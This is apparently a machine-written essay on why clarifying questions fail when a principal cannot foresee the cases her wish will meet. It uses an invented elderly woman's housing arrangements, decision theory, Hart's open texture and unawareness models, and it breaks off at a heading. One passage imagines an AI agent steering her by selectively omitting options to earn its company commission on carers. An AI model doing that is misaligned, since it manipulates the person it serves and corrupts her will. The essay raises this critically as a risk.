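# Limits of clarifying questions when the person asking cannot foresee what their wish will meet

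## What a clarifying question can settle and where it stops

Clarification is asking someone what their instruction means, or what they want, before or during the work. The need arises whenever one party acts for another, as when a solicitor acts for a client, a doctor for a patient, or an AI system for its user. The principal is the person whose will the work should carry out, and the agent is the human or machine that acts on the instruction. Principals seldom say everything that matters, so agents have to guess or ask.

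An agent can follow a principal's words to the letter and still do something the principal would reject. A better standard is the principal's considered will, meaning what they would endorse after adequate information and reflection. A clarifying question is useful to the extent that the reply brings the agent closer to that will. Asking works well when the principal already knows the answer and left it out, but less well, and sometimes not at all, when they have no answer to give.

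Ruth, an invented principal, is 74 and lives alone in the house where she raised her children. An agent pays her bills, arranges repairs and deals with her bank. She tells it, "I want to go on living in my own home as long as possible." The wish is sincere and expressed in ordinary words, but the agent still has to decide what to do about it.

### Choosing between known readings

By "home", Ruth might mean this house, with its garden and its stairs, or any dwelling of her own, in which case a ground-floor flat near the shops would suit her better and for longer. Suppose the agent gives the first reading a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.3. Acting on the right reading is worth 10, acting on the wrong one is worth 0, and asking subtracts 1 for Ruth's time and patience.

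If the agent acts without asking, it should keep the house and adapt it, with an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it asks, Ruth tells it which reading is right, and it acts on her answer and gets 10, minus 1 for asking. That leaves 9, so asking is worth 2 more than acting without asking.

The calculation is a small case of what decision theorists call the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a general form of it for AI agents that must either ask or commit. Let θ stand for a possible intent of the principal, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for the worth of act a if θ is the true intent. The best the agent can expect by acting now is

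$$V(b)=\max_{a}\sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a).$$

A question q may bring any of several answers y. Each answer would change the agent's probabilities from b to b_y, and the agent would then pick the best act afresh. With c as the cost of asking, the net value of the question is

$$\text{Net value}(q)=\sum_{y}p(y\mid q,b)\,V(b_y)-V(b)-c.$$

For Ruth this gives (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10) − 7 − 1 = 2, as before. The agent should ask the question with the highest figure if that figure is positive, and otherwise proceed without asking.

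The value of asking depends on how sure the agent already is, how much the right reading is worth, and how reliable the answer is. If the agent had been 90 per cent sure that Ruth meant this house, acting without asking would have yielded 9, and the question would have gained nothing. If the right reading had been worth only 3, an answer could have added at most 0.9, less than the 1 deducted for asking. If Ruth's reply had matched her real meaning only eight times in ten, the agent could have expected 8 from following it, minus 1 for asking, which equals the 7 it could have expected without asking. Under this formula, a question is therefore worth more when people know their own answer, and its value falls quickly when they do not.

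An answer must also be able to change what the agent does. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the known result that, before counting costs, an ideal agent never expects to do worse by learning more, and expects to do better only if different answers could lead it to act differently. If the boiler has failed in January, the agent will call the plumber whatever Ruth means by "home", so asking her first only delays the repair. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that an answer that doesn't change the agent's beliefs may still have value if it changes what the agent has authority to do. For example, Ruth's "yes" to a sale matters even if the agent was sure she would say it.

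Some systems use a simpler test and ask the question that most reduces their uncertainty, which is called maximizing information gain. Ruth's two readings carry about 0.88 bits of uncertainty, and a clear answer removes all of it. But if the agent is evenly divided on whether she likes her tea at four or at five, a question about tea removes a full bit, so it scores higher than the question about her house. Information gain doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two tests on ambiguous factual queries, using a small language model and a simulated user. The agent that reasoned about value reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions, while the agent that reasoned about information gain asked up to nine and stayed just below 0.54. Since the scores were so close, most of the benefit was that the user had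 fewer questions to answer.

Information gain can nonetheless be a useful training signal. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to assist an AI agent that serves simulated retail and airline customers. After each of the agent's actions, the model decides whether to ask the customer a question. During training, it earned a reward when the exchange raised the probability it gave to the customer's true goal. Not asking earned zero, so a question that only added clutter scored worse than no question. Across five different agents, average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 0.3 extra steps per task. A larger model without this training asked about twice as often and made the agents perform slightly worse than they did with no questions at all.

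In that experiment, one agent's success rate was 15.4 per cent without clarification, 17.8 per cent with the trained questioner, and 18 per cent when the researchers gave it the customer's full goal at the start. The questions provided almost all the benefit of knowing the goal, which was possible because the goal had been written down before anyone asked. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their reward depends on such a goal and that real users may give noisy or incomplete replies.

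Other tests of clarification make the same assumption. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) count asking clarifying questions among six behaviours with which an AI assistant supports a person's capacity to shape their own future. Each test query leaves out crucial information, and an assistant loses four points out of ten if its question misses the most critical piece. They concede that an experienced user may know a request is ambiguous and still prefer a useful guess to a delay. In the formula, such a user has a high c. Neither the scoring nor the concession covers a user who could not supply the missing information if asked.

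### A case that is not on the list

The formula sums over a list of possible intents, which someone has to supply. In the games Dong and colleagues used, the task came with a list of a hundred animals, one of which the agent had to guess, or fifteen diseases, one of which the patient had. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose the candidates, five at a time in their question-answering tests.

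Now suppose that two old friends of Ruth's are about to buy a large house together and will invite her to join them. Neither she nor the agent has thought of this. The agent's list still has two readings, this house and any dwelling of her own. If the agent considered asking how she would feel about sharing a house with friends, it would predict "no" on either reading, because a shared house is neither this house nor a dwelling of her own. That reply would leave the probabilities at 0.7 and 0.3 and would not change the best act. The net value of the question is therefore 7 − 7 − 1 = −1, so the agent does not ask.

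Adding the missing case to the list with probability zero would change nothing, since updating on an answer multiplies the old probability, and zero times anything is zero. Adding an entry called "something else" with a probability of, say, 5 per cent would avoid the zero, but the formula also requires the value of each act if "something else" were true, and the answers Ruth would then give. Nobody can fill in those figures for an undescribed case.

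Economists use the term unawareness for not having a possibility in mind at all, as distinct from thinking it unlikely. *The value of information and the value of awareness* (Quiggin, 2013) shows that learning of a possibility has a value separate from that of finding out whether it is true. In its simplest example, a person must prepare for one of two equally likely states of the world before knowing which will come. Preparing wholly for one state yields 2 if it comes and nothing otherwise. Someone who knows of only one state prepares wholly for it and gets 1 on average. Someone who knows of both, but not which is coming, picks the best compromise, which yields m either way. Someone who also knows which is coming gets 2. Awareness is therefore worth m − 1 and information 2 − m. These always add up to 1, so information is worth less when awareness is worth more.

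Which of them matters more depends on how well a single plan can cover both states. If preparing for one state reduces preparation for the other by the same amount, m is 1 and awareness adds nothing. If one plan can serve both almost perfectly, m is close to 2 and nearly all the gain comes from having thought of the second state. Many of Ruth's arrangements look like the second case. A clause in her care contract that lets her change address would cost little, and with it nobody would need to know whether she will move. The agent leaves the clause out only because the idea of moving in with friends has not come up.

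A capable language model has read about friends who grow old together under one roof, so it will often list a shared house as a possibility, even if Ruth never would. The formula can then assign a value to the question, but this relies on a further assumption. In the model of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, the user's intent is complete and fixed before the conversation starts, though hidden from the agent, and the user answers by consulting it. An agent that asks Ruth about the shared house on this basis assumes that she has already decided about a house she has never imagined.

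### Ambiguity and three gaps

To tell an ambiguous wish from one with something missing, imagine a perfect record of everything Ruth believed and wanted when she spoke. The record would show what she meant by "home", so the agent's first question was about ambiguity. Other questions would have no answer in the record, and those are about something missing from the wish.

The friends' invitation is one of these. Ruth's words "as long as possible" seem to rule out the shared house, but she said them thinking of the care home she dreads, not of sharing a house with two friends she has known for forty years. The invitation is an unconsidered contingency, a situation that bears on her wish but that she has never thought about.

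Ruth's preferences about safety have a different gap. She has fallen once on the stairs. A carer who sleeps in the house would make it less likely that she lies undiscovered after another fall, but would also put a stranger in the next room every night. Ruth has often thought about falls, but she doesn't know how much independence she would give up for how much safety. Her preference may be unformed, meaning that she could form one after a fortnight's trial with a carer. Or it may be incomplete, meaning that even after the trial she would neither prefer one arrangement nor consider the two exactly equal. If the agent presses her for a figure, she will probably give one, but she may have put it together on the spot.

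To stay in the house for another twenty years, Ruth may also have to borrow against it. Interest would build up, and the lender would be repaid from the sale of the house when she dies or moves out. The agent can show her that a £100,000 loan at 6 per cent, compounded for twenty years, becomes a debt of about £321,000, and she can follow that. She would find it much harder to judge how a smaller inheritance would affect the prospects of her grandchildren, now six and nine, in a housing and labour market decades away. She cares about them and would like to answer, but the consequence is too remote for her to know what she would be accepting.

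In practice the gaps overlap. The friends' house also raises the question of independence and has effects far in the future. But the gaps need different remedies, because a minute is enough to tell Ruth about an invitation she had not expected, but not to tell her how much a night alone in her own house is worth to her.

Research on clarifying questions has begun to examine whether users can answer them. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, finds that answerable questions tend to concern behaviour the user can observe and to avoid internal details the user would not know. This is sound advice when the answer exists but the user doesn't know it. Someone better placed could look up an internal detail in the program, but Ruth's view of the shared house is not written down anywhere.

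### Hart's toy motor-car

The classic account of why such answers are missing comes from the philosophy of law, where the principal is a legislature and its agents are the officials and judges who apply its rules. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart (1961) starts from the fact that a legislature cannot direct each citizen individually, so it has to use general words for classes of people, acts and things. General words have plain cases, which people recognise easily because they have met them many times and agree about them, and other cases that share only some features of the plain ones. A rule banning vehicles from the park clearly covers a motor-car, but for bicycles and roller skates there are reasons on both sides and no agreed usage to decide between them. Rules about how to interpret words reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because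 they also consist of general words. Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture.

Hart also argues that we should not want, even as an ideal, a rule so detailed that it settles every case in advance. Longer and more careful rules might cure the trouble with language, but "we are men, not gods," and people who make rules for the future have two handicaps, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim".

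We could provide for every case beforehand if the world had a finite number of features and we knew them all and every way they could combine, but we do not live in such a world. According to Hart, this inability to anticipate "brings with it" an indeterminacy of aim. On his view, a legislature that cannot foresee future cases lacks more than facts about them, because its aim is also unsettled in some directions.

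The legislators who banned vehicles from the park had certain examples in mind, the car, the bus and the motor-cycle. They decided that peace and quiet in the park was worth excluding these machines, and to that extent their aim is determinate. Then a child arrives with an electric toy motor-car. Someone must now decide whether to give up a little of that peace for the pleasure of children who use such toys. The legislators never weighed those two interests against each other. Hart concludes that they have not settled the question because they did not anticipate it. Once they face it, they can choose. Their choice then makes their aim more definite and, as a by-product, settles what "vehicle" means in the rule.

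Suppose a park keeper telephones the legislators and asks whether they meant "vehicle" to include toy cars. If Hart is right, they hadn't settled that question when they wrote the rule. They can answer honestly only by deciding it now, though they might report the decision as what they had meant all along. Ruth is in the same position when her agent asks whether she meant "my own home" to exclude a house shared with friends.

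Precise wording would not fully solve this problem. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, traces the phrase "open texture" to the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who used it for the doubts that arise about almost any term under bizarre conditions, such as a metal that behaves like gold in every chemical test but gives off a new kind of radiation. Bix argues that Hart used the phrase differently and that his case for judicial discretion rests mainly on policy, meaning how best to apply rules, rather than on the nature of language. Hart's text supports this reading at least in part, because Hart presents the two handicaps as a reason that is independent of the vagueness of words. Ruth could remove all doubt about which building she meant by replacing "my own home" with her full postal address, but she would still not have compared it with the friends' house.

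A stronger challenge came from Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958. Schauer, writing in the *New York University Law Review* for the debate's fiftieth anniversary, recalls Fuller's example of a truck put up in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in a seemingly plain case, without understanding its purpose. If he is right, an agent who understands the purpose can deal with some cases that the principal never imagined. A truck that never moves doesn't disturb the park's peace, so the keeper can leave it there without asking anyone. Likewise, if a burst pipe forces Ruth into a hotel for a week, her agent need not wonder whether it has gone against her wish.

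That narrows Hart's claim, because an unforeseen case is not always unsettled. His word "relative" allows for this. He notes that we can safely make a rule against killing before most of its cases arise, because so few circumstances would make us weigh the matter differently. But knowing a purpose does not settle a new case that sets it against something else the principal values. A keeper who knows that the ban exists for quiet cannot tell from that how much quiet the legislators would give up for the children. Similarly, an agent who knows that Ruth wants her own front door and her own routines cannot tell how much of them she would give up for company at breakfast.

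### Four views of what the agent should do

Views differ on what Ruth's agent should do about the matters her sentence leaves open. One view is that the agent should anticipate the friends' invitation and ask her about it early, while the answer can still shape her plans. Others reply that Ruth first needs facts, examples or a trial to help her form an answer, and that the agent learns little from a reply she gives before then. A third approach is for the agent not to ask, but to infer what she would have said from what it knows of her life and values. Hart's own recommendation is to leave some issues to be decided later, which for Ruth would mean waiting until the friends have found a house and she can visit it.

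## The view that the agent should foresee the cases and ask about them

Ruth has never thought about sharing a house with friends, but her agent can raise the possibility by saying, "Suppose two old friends bought a big house and offered you a room." On this view, a principal needs no foresight as long as a better-informed agent has it, because raising a case is enough to make her aware of it.

Hart's toy motor-car gives the view some support, because a clerk who had thought of such toys could have made the legislators decide about them before the vote. Ruth also has a practical reason to want to be asked early. If she hears about the shared house before she signs a long care contract or borrows against her own house, her answer can still affect those decisions. Even if she has no answer yet, she can ask for a care contract that lets her change address.

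In 2016, in early formal work on machines that learn what people want, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-authors described what are now called assistance games. A person and a robot share a score that only the person knows how to compute, and the robot has to infer the scoring rule from what the person does. Because the person can score every outcome from the start, the robot does not have to foresee anything on her behalf. In 2023 Belinda Li and co-authors partly departed from this approach by having language models interview people about their preferences, using open questions and invented borderline cases. Participants reported that the interviews raised considerations they had not anticipated.

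*Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?* (Rinehart, 2025) makes a more recent argument, based on cost. It starts from an economic model by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry of why even billion-dollar contracts rely on phrases such as "best efforts". Before signing, the parties pay drafting costs to think of contingencies and word them precisely. Afterwards, they pay costs of proof if someone alleges a breach. In the model, even tiny drafting costs make a vague contract the best one. If a contract has ten levels of performance and someone proposes an eleventh, slightly better than "good", the drafters must distinguish it from all the others. The number of distinctions grows with the square of the number of levels, while the new level helps only in the few cases that fall between two existing ones. Costs of proof don't have this effect, because the parties pay them only for what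 actually happens.

Rinehart suggests that language models could bring drafting costs close to zero and write clauses for cases that no human would think of. If the model of contracts is right, contracts should then become more complete. But he cautions that there may be computational limits to listing every contingency, that courts may not accept an AI system's logs as evidence, and that American states forbid non-lawyers to draft legal documents for others. Even if an agent could write ten thousand clauses for Ruth overnight, she would still have to read them and decide what she thought of each.

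### What it means to be unaware

An agent that raises new cases needs to track what its principal has and hasn't thought of, and this is hard to represent. Economists usually describe a person's knowledge with a list of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. An event is a set of states, such as those in which the friends send their invitation. A person knows that an event has occurred if it holds in every state she considers possible.

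In the ordinary version of this model, anyone who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't know it, like a patient waiting for a test result. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives an example that doesn't fit the model, taken from the economist Oliver Hart. When Hart was planning his own house, he failed to foresee that city regulations would not let him put the driveway where he wanted it. He didn't know about the rule, and he didn't know that he didn't know, because the question had not occurred to him.

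Dekel and colleagues asked whether some looser model built on the same list of states could represent such a person. They write K(E) for the states in which she knows the event E, U(E) for the states in which she is unaware of it, and ¬ for "not". They require three things of unawareness:

1. If she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
2. She never knows, of a specific event, that she is unaware of it.
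3. If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Each of these is hard to deny. The trouble starts when we add that she knows trivial truths, which hold in every state. Take a state in which Ruth is unaware of the invitation. She is then unaware of being unaware of it, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know of her unawareness. But nobody ever knows that she is unaware of a specific event, so "she doesn't know of her unawareness" holds in every state and is itself a trivial truth. With Ω for the set of all states and ∅ for the empty set, the argument is

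$$U(E)\subseteq U(U(E))\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E)))=\neg K(\Omega)=\varnothing.$$

To be unaware of anything, Ruth would have to miss a trivial truth, which is impossible in every state of the model. If we let her miss trivial truths but still assume that whoever knows a thing also knows whatever follows from it, then she knows nothing at all in any state where she is unaware of one event.

Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to using the same state to describe the world both as the analyst sees it and as the person sees it. If Ruth has never thought of the invitation, the possibilities she has in mind leave it out altogether. One repair gives her states of her own, in which some statements are neither true nor false. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, developed a more general model that works for several people at once. Others think the standard model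 can do more than the theorem suggests. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish three notions of awareness and see no reason why the standard model cannot represent two of them. Rathke (2024), in *Revisiting the state-space model of unawareness*, proposes a definition of knowledge that lets the standard model represent unawareness.

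Whoever is right about the mathematics, the theorem points to a mistake that Ruth's agent could easily make, which is to assume that its list of cases matches what she has in mind. It would then treat her reply about the shared house as a view she already held, when its question had only just given her the idea.

People can still know that they are missing something. Dekel and colleagues show the limits of this knowledge with a story about Dr Watson, who doesn't hear the dog bark one night and fails to conclude that nobody broke in. They reject one model of the story because it makes Watson unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, yet aware that this is what he is unaware of. Watson may well know that he has overlooked something, but he cannot know which thing. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) describes principals such as regulators and chief executives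 in the same way. They may be unsure whether they have considered every kind of cost, but they cannot know that they have missed a particular one. Ruth can tell her agent, "There are bound to be things I haven't thought of." That is a good reason to employ an agent with a longer list, but it gives the agent no hint about where to look.

### Putting a number on surprises

The agent's list will have gaps too. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) offers a way to allow for gaps without knowing what is in them. Its main example is a British governor in colonial India who wanted fewer cobras in the city and paid a bounty for each dead one. Local people bred cobras for the money, many of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more than before.

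In the main part of their model, a decision-maker believes one or more theories of how the world works and chooses the action with the best expected results. She never considers that all her theories might be wrong. Towards the end, Halpern and colleagues add a decision-maker who does consider it. She values an action a at

$$\text{Value}(a)=\xi(a)\,v^{*}+\bigl(1-\xi(a)\bigr)\times\text{ordinary value}(a).$$

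Here ξ(a) is her estimate of the chance that the action will lead to something none of her theories can explain, and v* is her guess at the value of such a surprise. The ordinary value is the value her theories predict, including the benefit of using what she learns in later choices.

In their figures, the governor expects −1 if he pays the bounty and −2 if he doesn't, so he pays, and gets −5. Suppose he had allowed for surprises, setting v* at −5 and the chance of a surprise at ξ if he paid and zero if he did nothing. If we ignore later periods, the bounty is then worth −1 − 4ξ to him, and he should refuse to pay it if ξ is above one in four. He only has to suspect that paying for dead snakes could go badly wrong in some way, even if he never imagines snake farms.

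Ruth's agent can use the same formula to decide whether to ask an open question, such as "Is there anything about how you'd like to live that I haven't mentioned?" In the earlier calculation, acting without asking was worth 7, and asking reduced that value by 1. An open question changes nothing on the agent's existing list, so its ordinary value is 6. If the agent sees a 30 per cent chance that Ruth will say something it had not imagined, asking is worth 0.3v* + 4.2. If v* is 10, that makes 7.2, and the agent should ask. If v* is 9, it makes 6.9, and the agent should act without asking. The agent has no evidence for choosing between 9 and 10, so it must guess. The model also uses the same v* for every action, so a surprise in conversation counts for as much as a surprise after the house is sold.

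### Asking what matters instead of what might happen

A defender of the view can reply that the agent need not list events. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, made this argument about business contracts. Economists often explained vague contracts by saying that the parties cannot foresee or describe everything that may happen. Maskin and Tirole answered that only payoffs matter, meaning how well off each party ends up. If the parties can put probabilities on their possible payoffs, the contract can specify payoffs, and the parties can fill in the physical details later. It could refer to "option 3", with a stated value to the buyer and cost to the seller, before anyone knew what option 3 would be. They proved that, under certain conditions, parties who cannot describe the future do as well as parties who can.

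It is hard to keep both sides honest because a court cannot observe what a product is worth to its buyer. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a simple version of the solution. A seller does research that determines how valuable a product will be, and the buyer invests in a component that makes the product cheaper to produce. Once the product exists, the buyer announces its value and the seller announces its cost. The price rises with both figures, which tempts the buyer to understate the value.

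If the product is worth 10 to the buyer and he says 6, the seller can challenge him. The buyer then pays a fine, and the seller offers him a choice between no trade at no charge and one unit at a price of 8. A buyer who valued the product at 6 would refuse to pay 8. This buyer gains 2 by accepting, which reveals that he lied. If he had told the truth, the seller could not have found a pair of offers that would lead him to contradict his announcement, and would have owed a penalty twice the size of the fine for a failed challenge. Both sides therefore do best by telling the truth, and the contract can rely on the announced value and cost instead of a description of the product.

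Ruth and her agent can use the idea without the fines. The agent asks how much she values her own front door, her garden, company at meals and money for her grandchildren, instead of asking about friends' houses and new bus routes. When the invitation arrives, the agent works out how well the shared house would provide each of these and advises her. Half an hour of such questions might cover many events that neither of them had imagined.

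Critics of the theorem first attacked the fines. Segal, and Oliver Hart with John Moore, pointed out that the two sides can renegotiate. The fine for a failed challenge has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who would receive it would have a reason to make fair challenges fail. But just before the fine is due, both sides would rather cancel it and share the money. Maskin replies that the contract can replace the fine with a coin toss that decides whether the challenger pays the buyer a large sum or the buyer pays the challenger the same sum. The buyer gains nothing on average, but a challenger who dislikes risk will fear the toss as much as a fine. Although this dispute matters a good deal between companies, it matters very little to Ruth because she can change her instructions whenever she likes.

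The theorem's other conditions matter more to Ruth. Maskin and Tirole require that the best contract treat two situations alike whenever the parties' preferences about what to do next are the same in both. They note that the standard model of an employer and an employee breaks this condition. The employer's profit may have no effect on what either wants to do next, but a good contract still pays the employee more when profit is high, because high profit is some evidence of hard work. Similarly, if Ruth's savings fall by £20,000, she will want to know whether markets fell or her agent forgot to renew the insurance, even if her choices from then on are the same either way.

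The most serious reply is that people may not foresee the payoffs either. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) discusses a tension throughout the literature between assuming that the parties are rational and assuming that foreseeing events and writing them down takes them effort. The theorem requires that people who cannot say what will happen can still say how likely they are to end up at each level of well-being. Maskin concedes that "it may well be too much to expect" such forecasts of real people, and that nobody had yet produced a useful model of parties with realistic limits.

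Ruth could fail to foresee her payoffs in two ways. She might move in with her friends and find that she most enjoys cooking for people who come home hungry. After years of living alone, she would not have listed that among the things that mattered to her. Or she might have listed everything relevant but never decided how much privacy she would give up for company. H. L. A. Hart called this indeterminacy of aim. She would have to decide this before she could forecast how well off the shared house would make her. Maskin and Tirole's theorem therefore deals with ignorance of fact by assuming that the aim is already determinate. Asking Ruth what matters to her will work well when an unforeseen event affects only things whose relative importance she knows, as when the council moves her bus stop, but it will help much less with her friends' invitation.

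### Counting the cases

If questions about what matters don't cover enough, the agent has to go back to asking about events, and the number of cases grows very quickly. Suppose only twenty yes-or-no circumstances bear on where Ruth should live, such as whether she can climb stairs, whether house prices fall and whether her daughter moves abroad. They can combine in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways. If Ruth spent a minute on each case, eight hours a day, she would need almost six years and would be 80 by the end.

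No sensible agent would ask about them all. Twenty questions would cover twenty circumstances only if each affected Ruth's wishes separately, and circumstances interact. She might accept a carer at night if she could no longer manage the stairs, and a loan against the house if the roof needed replacing, but refuse to have both at once, because she would be paying interest on a loan to stay in a house she shared with a stranger. Twenty circumstances form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The agent can use the value of information to skip combinations where her answer would not change what it does. But this requires predicting her answers, and the agent cannot easily predict how two circumstances would jointly affect her wishes until it has asked about some of them together.

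Twenty is also a generous assumption, because it supposes that somebody has a complete list of the circumstances. According to Hart, people who make rules for the future lack such a list. The agent should therefore ask about only a few cases that are reasonably likely, serious if handled wrongly, and affected by something Ruth is about to do. The friends' invitation meets these conditions if she is about to sign a ten-year care contract.

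### When the agent has not thought of the case either

A language model's list can be very long and still omit the fact that matters, such as a clause in Ruth's deeds that forbids a stairlift or a neighbour's plan to sell to a developer. Asking more questions will not necessarily expose the gap. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that prays every morning before dawn because its members believe the sun will not rise otherwise. They have never missed a day, so they have never seen evidence against the belief. The governor with his cobras found out that he was wrong, but an agent that asks only about cases on its own list is closer to the tribe. Ruth answers its questions, her answers match the replies it expected, and it has no reason to think that the list is too short.

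Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, study a learning program that discovers an unlisted situation only by arriving in it. The program gives the new situation the average value of those it already knows, then learns from experience. They prove that its average shortfall against the best possible policy shrinks towards zero as it makes more attempts. The proof assumes that, with high probability, no unlisted situation is worth more than the average known one. This is a reasonable precaution for their example, a spacecraft leaving its home planet, but a poor assumption for Ruth, because her friends' house may suit her better than anything on the agent's list. The program also returns to its starting point after every attempt, which Ruth cannot do once she has sold her house.

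Other people can supply some of the missing cases. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* models a principal who can do nothing about her suspicion that she has missed something. Its discussion section mentions mechanisms outside the model that reward all participants for pooling what they are aware of. Ruth's daughter, doctor and neighbours each know things about her future that neither she nor the agent knows. Ruth also knows things the agent doesn't, which is the best argument for asking her an open question now and then.

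### Who chooses the cases

Since nobody can go through a million cases, the agent has to choose which ones Ruth hears about, and that choice gives it influence over her answers. Sarah Auster and Nicola Pavoni have studied this in models of delegation under limited awareness. In one model, an investor relies on an intermediary who knows of more investment projects than she does. The intermediary generally has an incentive to tell her about very safe and very risky projects, but not about those in between. Without a middle option to fall back on, the investor has more to lose by overruling him.

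Suppose the company that runs Ruth's agent earns a commission on live-in carers. The agent describes a care home, then describes nights alone in a house with stairs, and asks whether she would prefer a carer who sleeps in the house. She says yes. Everything the agent told her was true and her answer was sincere, but the agent did not mention the friends, or an alarm she could wear round her neck. Her answer is therefore not her untampered will, meaning a will the agent has not steered towards the answer it prefers or finds convenient. An agent whose company earns no commission could do the same harm by asking only about arrangements that are easy to book.

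Ruth would find an omission hard to notice. Like Watson, she may suspect that something is missing, but she cannot complain about an option she has never heard of. When the agent raises a new case, she learns that her earlier picture was incomplete, and she could take that as a reason to ask what else is missing. She could also put that question to an adviser who earns nothing from carers.

### Less checking after a question

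Ruth can also protect herself by checking the agent's plans before she accepts them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that people check less after an assistant has asked them clarifying questions. The researchers gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Each task had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference left open. For half the participants, the assistant asked about the open preferences in two of the three parts before answering. For the other half, it answered straight away.

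Each participant did three tasks. The assistant's answer was correct in one, and in each of the other two the researchers had planted an error that broke a stated requirement. For participants who had answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other was in the part it had not. The errors never contradicted a preference the participant had just expressed. In a task about a smart lock, for example, a participant might say they would rather install it themselves. The flawed answer respected this but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the brief required installation within one. The brief stayed on the screen, so participants could find the error by comparing the answer with the brief.

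| Answers accepted unchanged | No questions asked | Questions asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Answers with an error | 39% | 52% |
| Error in a part the assistant asked about | – | 60% |
| Error in the part it did not ask about | – | 43% |

Part of the increase is welcome, because people also accepted more correct answers and asked for fewer changes based on taste. But those who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 for the others. They felt that the assistant understood them better and that they had less need to double-check, though their general trust in it did not differ significantly. Of those who had answered questions, 23 per cent pointed out the error when it was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 37 per cent when it was in the part it had not asked about.

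Zheng and colleagues cannot say exactly why. People may have felt a matter was settled once they had discussed it. Or they may have read the paragraph less critically because it followed their own choice, whereas the assistant chose at random for the preference it hadn't asked about. The participants also didn't have to live with the results, and Ruth might read a contract for her own care more closely. Still, the finding is awkward for a view that recommends raising more cases. If Ruth has insisted on a carer who doesn't smoke, and the agent then asks whether she prefers mornings or evenings, she may be less likely to notice that the contract has no clause about smoking. Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should run extra checks on the parts of a plan it has asked about, because users are least likely to catch its mistakes there.

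## The view that people must first be helped to form an answer

An agent can raise the right case at the right time and still learn nothing, because the person has not yet formed an answer. Suppose it asks Ruth, "How much privacy would you give up to be safer at night?" She has never weighed privacy against safety, and a clearer question wouldn't do that for her. Some researchers conclude that the agent should first give her something to form an answer from. It might describe how two other people of her age arrange their nights, explain what a carer can do after a fall that an alarm cannot, or draft a week's plan for her to object to.

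### Preferences that people build

This view comes from psychology. Paul Slovic opened *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with a story about three baseball umpires that he took from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Likewise, people who state a preference might be reporting an existing one with some error, might know it as surely as they know the multiplication table, or might not have one until somebody asks. Tversky and Thaler thought the evidence best fitted the third possibility.

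Much of that evidence concerns pairs of bets. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The riskier bet gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. But when the same players named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the riskier one, including 87 per cent of those who had chosen the safer one. Players who chose the safer bet but asked more for the riskier one could not have based both answers on a single ranking of the bets.

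The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit this result. They designed their experiments to rule out several explanations that would be harmless to economic theory, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, but the inconsistency remained. Other economists eventually eliminated it in markets where people repeated the bets, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they contradicted themselves. People can therefore learn to be consistent with enough practice, but Ruth will probably decide only once whether to sell her house.

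Slovic's account of how people construct preferences on the spot covers options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes and surgical treatments. He does not claim that people construct all their preferences this way, and Ruth, for example, can say at once how she likes her tea.

Baruch Fischhoff asked in 1991 whether there was anything "in there" for a questioner to elicit. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic answer that people hold basic values and have to construct specific preferences from them. Ruth, for example, values her privacy and doesn't want her daughter to worry. To work out from these values what she thinks about night carers, she will look for cues in a world that, as Fischhoff and his colleagues put it, "might be indifferent, helpful, or manipulative".

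In 1993 Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic considered surveys that ask what people would pay to protect a wetland or clean up the air. They thought survey designers should see themselves as architects who help people build a defensible answer, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. They recommended taking people through the different things at stake one by one and then combining the results. An agent that followed this advice would spend most of its time with Ruth going through what was at stake, and ask for her decision at the end.

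### A simulated user who learns

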